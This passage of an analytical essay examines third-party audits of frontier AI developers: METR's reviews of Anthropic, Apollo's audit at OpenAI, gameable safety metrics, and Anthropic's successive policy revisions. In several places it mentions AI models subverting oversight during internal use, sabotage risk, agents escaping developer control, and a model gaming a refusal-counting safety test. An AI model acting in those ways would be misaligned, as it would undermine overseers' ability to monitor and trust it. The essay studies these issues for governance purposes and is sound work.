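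Jurkovic and colleagues based METR's review solely on the internal version of the Risk Report and describe it as "relatively lightweight". They could test whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they had to take most of that evidence on trust. Anthropic could also redact any part of the review or veto its publication. It did neither, and METR reports that it made only minor changes after receiving the company's comments and that none of these changes altered a conclusion. Still, a veto limits how much readers can infer from published reviews, since they can't know whether the company has blocked others.

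Even this limited access changed METR's assessment of Anthropic's monitoring. The internal report contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and they led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all 186 pages of the public version could have come away with too favourable a view. A page count would therefore be a poor definition of "significantly redacted", since a few examples were enough to change an expert's opinion of a major safeguard.

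METR's review gave the public a second opinion on the "low" rating and pointed out weak evidence, but it did not turn "low" into a checkable claim. Another competent reviewer could have read the same report and reached a different view without either of them making a mistake.

### What developers let reviewers see and publish

Reviewers' access has varied between engagements. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts and a draft of its own internal review, and let METR interview staff. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. The October review therefore covered more capable models with less access than METR had before.

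Google, Meta and OpenAI have also admitted reviewers. They and Anthropic took part in a pilot assessment described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies might run without their developers' control. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

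Such statements tell readers how much of the reasoning they are missing. The terms of three recent engagements differ considerably:

| Engagement | What the reviewer can see | What the developer can keep out |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report | Anything, including the whole review |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | The internal Risk Report, scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers | Non-public information, though METR can disclose that redactions exist and whether its findings depend on them |
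| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

After Anthropic heavily redacted the November assessment, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them on grounds of safety and commercial sensitivity. The safety argument is reasonable, because a report on dangerous acceleration shouldn't teach competitors how to achieve it. But withholding that information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't tell which passages were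 redacted for which reason.

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo goes further in protecting unfavourable findings, but it restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Before publishing a fact learned in these conversations, Apollo must either establish it independently or get a formal attestation from OpenAI. If Apollo can do neither, the fact stays unpublished, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to attest to it and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

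Under the same agreement, the audit has produced more definite claims than a safety framework usually contains. A team of six will spend four months assessing four propositions, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A single confirmed attempt would refute the proposition that "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use", although Apollo will have to decide what counts as subversion. Another proposition, that "strong" evaluations do not bring out subversion, leaves more room for argument. Thezvi welcomes the programme but points out that it falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

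### Box-ticking and gamed measures

If auditors reward companies for definite claims, companies may concentrate on whatever the auditors can measure. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. People now usually cite a later version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits also change organisations, because managers build systems that produce evidence for auditors, who then check those systems instead of the work itself.

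Anthropic has described how this could happen with safety tests. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals but would fail a user in crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that existing evaluations can be easy to manipulate and hard to reproduce. The choice between multiple-choice and open-ended questions can also change the result. An auditor could therefore correctly certify a score that is a poor measure of safety.

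A precise numerical rule can also encourage companies to meet its wording while defeating its purpose, as happened at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Accounting rules at the time allowed a company to keep certain partnerships' debts off its own books if, among other conditions, outside investors supplied at least 3% of the capital. Enron built partnerships to meet that minimum, and investors could not see how much the company owed.

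The 3% threshold also helped to expose Enron. One partnership, Chewco, turned out not to have met it, and Enron had to restate its profits back to 1997. A rule requiring "adequate" outside investment would have been harder to game in that way, but Enron's managers could have defended Chewco as adequate. Vague rules make evasion less necessary, because a company can often do what it likes and still claim to have complied.

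In 2020 the German payments company Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of its supposed cash probably did not exist. Its auditor, the Big Four firm EY, had approved its accounts for years. According to the Financial Times, EY had for several of those years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money. Whether an account contains the money is a highly checkable question, but the auditor has to ask someone other than the client. Homewood and colleagues rate the Big Four highly for reputation and experience, but the Wirecard case is a reason to give more weight to how an auditor checks than to its reputation.

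Auditors can make a definite rule harder to game without making it vague. Alder, the invented company that promised to stop 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, could train its filter on those exact requests. The auditor could prevent this by drawing a fresh 1,000 from a private collection for each audit. The threshold would stay public and fixed, though outsiders would have to trust the auditor to keep each set of requests equally hard.

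Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming, choose their own methods and widen an audit when they find something unexpected. Regular deep reviews would cover slow-changing matters such as governance and safety culture, while a new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review. These measures should make box-ticking less rewarding, but each gives the auditor more discretion, so they depend on competent, independent auditors.

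David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and argued that people needed to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. Thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, agrees that people determined to game a set of rules will always find a way, but still wants rules and laws. Culture is harder to audit than a test score, though interviews can reveal something about it. For example, ten engineers might separately tell an auditor that nobody dares to delay a launch, which a signed checklist would not show.

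### Who pays the auditor and who can dismiss it

In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for other work, which gave it a strong reason not to upset its client. Homewood and colleagues expect the same problem in AI, especially for small auditors that get much of their income from one developer. They suggest choosing a reviewer that does not also sell the developer consulting or model evaluations. This conflicts somewhat with their advice to include an evaluation firm, since the firms that know a developer's models best have often already worked with that developer.

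METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Much of METR's work would be harder if the leading developers stopped cooperating.

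Critics also object to METR's personal ties. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

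METR criticised Anthropic's evidence or questioned a conclusion in each of its published reviews in May, October and November, which counts against the suspicion that these ties have silenced it. But in all three it accepted that the current risk was low or very low, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop using a model.

The objection about authority is harder to answer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, so that they could verify that it kept to its safety practices and commitments, and report incidents. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that six METR staff are to receive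 this access, but judges that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. Access for organisations like METR still depends on company policy, whereas a bank can't remove its examiner.

Auditors' financial ties to developers and their access to them need separate remedies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from a developer. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Developers could, for example, pay into a common fund that assigns an auditor to each of them. To stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, the paper proposes standard terms of engagement. If those terms included a fixed period of access, a developer that disliked the first findings could not end the audit early.

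## How developers have revised their policies under scrutiny

A developer can rewrite the policy its auditor is checking, even if it cannot dismiss the auditor. Frontier developers have revised their safety frameworks often since 2023, and the EU Code, SB 53 and outside reviews all appeared during that period. Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow because the company keeps old versions online and explains most changes.

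### Four lapses and a looser policy

Anthropic (2026) maintains a public log of updates to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the entry for October 2024, when version 2.0 replaced the original, the company reported four ways in which it had fallen short of the policy's exact wording:

- It finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the autonomy tasks listed in the policy without first updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required.
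- Some tests left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step.
- In one area of risk, it had not designed its tests to establish the promised sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic considered the effect on safety minimal. It extended the interval between tests to six months, because the shorter deadline had encouraged rushed work. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could estimate such margins confidently, and stopped specifying tests in advance. Instead, its staff would have to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold.

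These reasons are plausible, since a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. But Anthropic could tell it was three days late only because it had set itself a deadline, and it responded by relaxing that deadline. It did so after reviewing its own compliance, before either SB 53 or the Code existed. Evidently, a company can loosen exact promises because they are inconvenient, even when no regulator is enforcing them.

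In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define each safety level in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities don't fall into neat levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic reduced the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to stop from stealing a model. The policy had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. According to Anthropic's changelog, someone who wants a biological weapon is more likely to trick the model into helping than to steal it, and few employees would be capable of the theft.

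That argument may be right, but Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month, so it had relaxed the security standard shortly before it had to meet it. An auditor who checked only the current text in June would have missed this, although the changelog recorded the change and the reason for it.

### What Anthropic removed and added in version 3.0

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a passage from Anthropic's first policy, in which the company wrote that its safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training temporarily if it could not keep up with the necessary safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable.

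The commitment always had exceptions. Williams and Freund trace their history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. From version 2.0 of the policy, it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The later exception is much easier to meet, because such an emergency is very unlikely and less careful rivals are a normal part of competition.

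Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and changed the policy's basic design.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that safeguards can't make acceptable | Do not train or deploy, subject to the exception for careless rivals | Delay only in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still promised, whatever competitors do |
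| Security against state-level hackers | Expected at a later level, ASL-4 | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that could replace an entry-level researcher | Write a case showing how the company has reduced the risk | Threshold removed |
| Overall risk from Anthropic's models | No regular report | Risk Report every three to six months |
| Future safety work | Safeguards required at each level | Public roadmap of non-binding goals |

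Anthropic removed the threshold for entry-level research when its models were already close to it. On 10 February, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised when it released the previous model, and so voluntarily provided much of the analysis that crossing the threshold would have required. Anthropic removed the requirement two weeks later.

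Anthropic (2026) published a long but incomplete explanation of the rewrite. Williams and Freund note that the company removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations without giving a reason in the policy. The public log includes a marked-up comparison with the previous text (a redline) for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to use, but without one readers had to find the omissions themselves.

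### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four more times by July.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on checking |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | Redefined the automated-research threshold; confirmed that the company may pause when the policy doesn't require it | Clearer threshold, no new duty to pause |
| 3.2, 29 April | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review; required its approval of reviewers | Stronger, because management no longer controls every review |
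| 3.3, 26 May | Redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons; changed when the company must analyse a single model | More definite threshold |
| 3.4, 8 July | Redefined the automated-research threshold again; changed the rules on Risk Reports | Mixed |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in Anthropic, can appoint members of the company's board. Under version 3.0, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about who would review a Risk Report. A later revision let the trust veto reviewers and demand a review, which addressed part of the conflict of interest that arises when a company chooses its own auditor.

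The July version is hard to classify as simply stronger or weaker. Anthropic must now disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report, though it had already done this in practice. It must also share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, rather than with all staff who had regular clearance, as it had previously promised. The number is easy to check, but fewer people may see the full text, and Anthropic relies on those people to object if the public version leaves out too much. Anthropic said it made the change because it was growing and some information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

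A Risk Report can also now describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The report can therefore omit a model that staff began using three weeks before publication, although a separate rule may require an analysis of that model. Anthropic argued that a fixed date would let it write more thorough reports.

The July text also made the automated-research threshold harder to meet. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) required only that the trend "could lead" to even faster progress, but by version 3.4 this outcome had to seem likely. Anthropic explained the change in terms of what the threshold was meant to capture, but outsiders can't tell how much the company's position near the threshold affected the choice.

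The roadmap's goals are non-binding, but some are easier to check than the policy's commitments. For example, one goal was to match or outdo the bug bounty participants by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October. However, this result rests on Anthropic's own comparison of an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

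### The collective-action argument

Anthropic's main reason for dropping the implied pause is that one careful company can't keep the world safe by stopping alone. The argument has four steps:

1. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do.
2. If one developer pauses and the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry.
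4. A promise to pause alone could therefore leave the world less safe, so a company should make such a promise only if its competitors do the same.

The first step is hard to dispute. The second depends on how far ahead the careful company is, because a developer with a long lead can pause without being overtaken. Anthropic accepts this, and its new policy still provides for delay when the company has clear evidence of a significant lead. The third assumes that useful safety research needs the newest models, which is true of only some research.

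Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that the harmful situation it described had not yet arisen. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But Williams and Freund point out that a pause would also have credibly signaled that the company considered the risk serious, and might have pushed governments or competitors to act. They also argue that if collective action is the problem, then by its own logic Anthropic must press harder for regulation.

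In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down somewhat without a promise from its competitors. It delayed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 employees to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models as well.

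Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considered a six-week delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay weakens any claim that a developer can never risk stopping alone, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have stopped for a year, as its old policy might have required if the company had needed to build defences against state hackers.

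### When declaring a threshold is expensive

Anthropic's other argument is about honesty. Under its old policy, the company decided whether a model had reached a threshold, and deciding that it had could greatly harm the company. Williams and Freund summarise the objection that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare the threshold reached.

The incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon. A longer study in a real laboratory also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company in this position can choose either answer without lying, and would be tempted to choose the one that doesn't halt its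 business.

At the higher safety levels, Anthropic's policy might have required safeguards that no company could build alone. Anthropic cites research by RAND, an American policy research organisation, which found that the security needed against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined its later safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

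Events in 2026 give the argument some support. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, that it had met its automated-research threshold. The company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had stated that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. Under the rewritten policy, meeting the threshold no longer implied a pause, and Anthropic did not wait for a released model to clearly meet it before making the announcement.

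But there are other explanations. Models had continued to improve, and METR had published its findings on the company's acceleration five days earlier. A company selling shares can also face legal claims if it misleads investors about an important risk. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, which suggests the securities filing contributed to the disclosure at least as much as the safety policy did. METR could not publish some material, including Anthropic's forecasts for future models, so outsiders could not check the basis for the decision.

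The old policy did not always discourage caution. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted ASL-3 safeguards without being certain that its model needed them. Those safeguards were affordable, so this is compatible with the argument that very costly safeguards discourage developers from declaring that a model has reached the threshold. Another remedy is to let an outside evaluator decide. The evaluator would not lose revenue by declaring that the model had reached the threshold, and the safeguards could remain strict.

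### Was the pause ever a commitment?

Critics reply that a promise is useful only if the company keeps it when doing so becomes difficult. They say a company that removes a commitment just as it begins to bind never really had one. thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that governments and other developers will now find it harder to trust the company. He also thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, given that it was not going to keep the promise.

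Anthropic can answer that it had always reserved the right to amend the policy and that the policy included an exception for careless rivals, though that exception was in a footnote while the "public commitment" was in the opening paragraph. Williams and Freund write that many people understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

The dispute shows that a company can openly repeal even a checkable commitment, one with a clear trigger, a clear duty, available evidence and a visible history of changes. Outsiders can criticise the repeal, but they can't stop it. A notice period, which Anthropic's policy lacks, would at least give them time to object.

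Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three courses of action:

- Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused, which it believed would put less responsible developers in the lead.
- It could have kept the commitment and used the exception, which would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot.
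- It could drop the commitment and explain why.

They prefer the last, and had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the Risk Reports, which cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use and explain why the company decided to proceed. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They suggest commitments it could easily have made, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals or board approval before it releases a model above a certain capability level.

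This verdict seems right about candour, but it is too generous if Anthropic could have strengthened the exception instead. For example, the company could have required an outside body to confirm that a rival was ahead and poorly protected before it lowered any safeguard. Anthropic would then have been much less tempted to exaggerate the rival's recklessness.

Anthropic slowed down voluntarily in November, so removing a commitment did not mean that the company would never pause. But nobody could have used the February policy to predict the delay or insist on it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company's chief executive rejects a general pause in AI development but says that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. An outsider could check whether Anthropic had stopped, but not what it believed. Amodei hopes to formalise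 the company's recent voluntary steps over time, which could turn some of them into commitments again.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI announced the revised framework in a dated post that explained the changes.

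These conditions make the clause more checkable than an unconditional right to adjust, because OpenAI could not use it secretly without breaking its own policy. But the minimum level of protection depends on the rival. Suppose Alder, the invented company whose filter must stop 99% of dangerous requests, adopts the same clause. If Birch releases an equally capable model with a filter that stops 80%, Alder could reduce its requirement to 85% and still be more protective. If Birch's filter then dropped to 70%, Alder could lower its requirement again. Only Alder's own judgement about the overall risk would limit the decline.

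Anthropic replaced its exception with reporting duties. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors pose similar risks, its Risk Report must explain what it knows about those competitors, how the comparison affected its decision and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. An outsider can check whether the company followed this procedure, but it sets no minimum level of safety. Both companies' texts are therefore less strict than the AI Office's view that companies should rely on competitors' conduct only in exceptional circumstances.

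Google DeepMind has both extended and loosened its policy. In September 2025 it published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework and announced that it had added a threshold for harmful manipulation. SaferAI's researchers recorded that the wording on governance and automated research had also become looser. Someone who read only the announcement would have learned about the new threshold, but judging the effect of the other edits required comparing the texts.

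### One policy for the public and another for the law

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary, and the company now uses public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its duties under SB 53, New York's law and the EU rules. OpenAI also has a Frontier Governance Framework for the American state laws, in addition to its Preparedness Framework.

The difference is clearest for cyberattacks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. It uses "catastrophic risk" for threats on the scale of human extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, and leaves legal definitions to the compliance documents. The legal documents have to cover much smaller disasters:

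| Question | Voluntary policy, version 3.4 | What the law or Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a threshold for cyberattacks? | No | SB 53 requires the company to describe its thresholds for catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks; the Code requires measurable tiers |
| How much harm is catastrophic? | Existential or global in scale, with no number | Under SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
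| Who can enforce it? | Nobody directly | California's attorney general, and the AI Office for duties under the AI Act |

If a model carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and caused $2 billion in damage, this would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under the voluntary policy's definition. The legal requirements for this risk are broader and, at least for the amount of harm, easier to check. But neither SB 53 nor the Code guarantees that the public will see a test score that triggers safeguards.

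Legal coverage of automated research is narrower. The Code leaves out purely internal models. SB 53 covers them, but it defines catastrophe by the harm done in a single incident, not by AI progress becoming too fast to control. Anthropic's voluntary policy has a threshold for that acceleration and requires the company to explain in its Risk Reports whether its models' benefits justify their risks.

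Keeping the documents separate could make the voluntary one more ambitious. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would reach its testing goal by January 2027. Its lawyers might have objected to putting the goal in a framework that the state could fine it for breaking. In a separate roadmap, the company could publish the goal and risk only embarrassment if it fell short.

The drawback is that a promise may have no legal force if it appears only in the voluntary document. If Anthropic's compliance document is its official framework under SB 53, breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy would not by itself violate the duty to follow a published framework. Anthropic writes that the voluntary policy "may serve some regulatory requirements", which leaves the boundary between the two documents unclear. California could still pursue false statements about catastrophic risk in either document.

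Companies therefore have a reason to put what the law requires in one document and anything more in the other. An outsider who wants to know what a developer has promised has to read both and work out which promises a regulator can enforce.

### Did the laws cause the changes?

Developers made several revisions close to the dates when new rules appeared or took effect, but other factors explain some of them better than the law does.

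| Event | What a developer did around that time | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code published, July 2025 | Google DeepMind added manipulation in September | Its own research; updates it already planned |
| SB 53 in force, January 2026 | Anthropic adopted a separate compliance framework, then dropped its implied pause in February | For the pause, competition and the cost of future safeguards |
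| Illinois House passed SB 315, May 2026 | OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework the same day | Few, since OpenAI designed it to match state laws |
| AI Office gained enforcement powers, 2 August 2026 | OpenAI outlined how its work met the Code | Reassuring European customers |

The compliance frameworks are the best evidence that laws change what companies write, because the companies wrote them to satisfy those laws. OpenAI's account of how it meets the Code is also easy to connect to enforcement, since Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported it on 31 July, two days before the AI Office could begin investigating. Neither example shows that the companies changed how they build or release models, because a company can write a new document about its existing practices.

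The Code has probably also affected which risks companies cover, though this is less certain. Google signed the Code, which requires tiers for manipulation, and its AI laboratory added a manipulation threshold about two months after the Code was published. OpenAI had done the opposite in April 2025, moving persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework and into other policies. It later signed the Code too, so it must address manipulation, but it can do so in a separate compliance document without returning persuasion to the framework.

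Regulation less easily explains Anthropic's decision to drop the pause. The company's reasons included slow government action, an anti-regulatory political climate and unclear evidence of danger. It complained that there was too little regulation, since it could not count on the law to hold its competitors to the same standard. It had also begun loosening numerical commitments in 2024, before any of these laws took effect.

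Anthropic's changes as a whole look more like an attempt to avoid burdens it could not bear than an attempt to avoid outside scrutiny, though the two motives overlap. It largely kept the safeguards it had already built and dropped the promises that might stop future development. It also added regular Risk Reports and admitted outside reviewers, whereas a company trying mainly to avoid scrutiny would probably have published less. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine a company for breaking a pause promise in the company's legal framework, which gives any developer another reason to leave such promises out.

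Meta could provide a better test because it has not signed the Code but is large enough to fall under SB 53 if it trains a sufficiently large model. If signatories' frameworks became more measurable after July 2025 and Meta's did not, the Code would be a more likely cause than a general improvement in the science. Researchers could use SaferAI's 65 criteria to make this comparison, but they would have to score the compliance frameworks too, because a developer may have put its most measurable wording there and left its voluntary policy vague.
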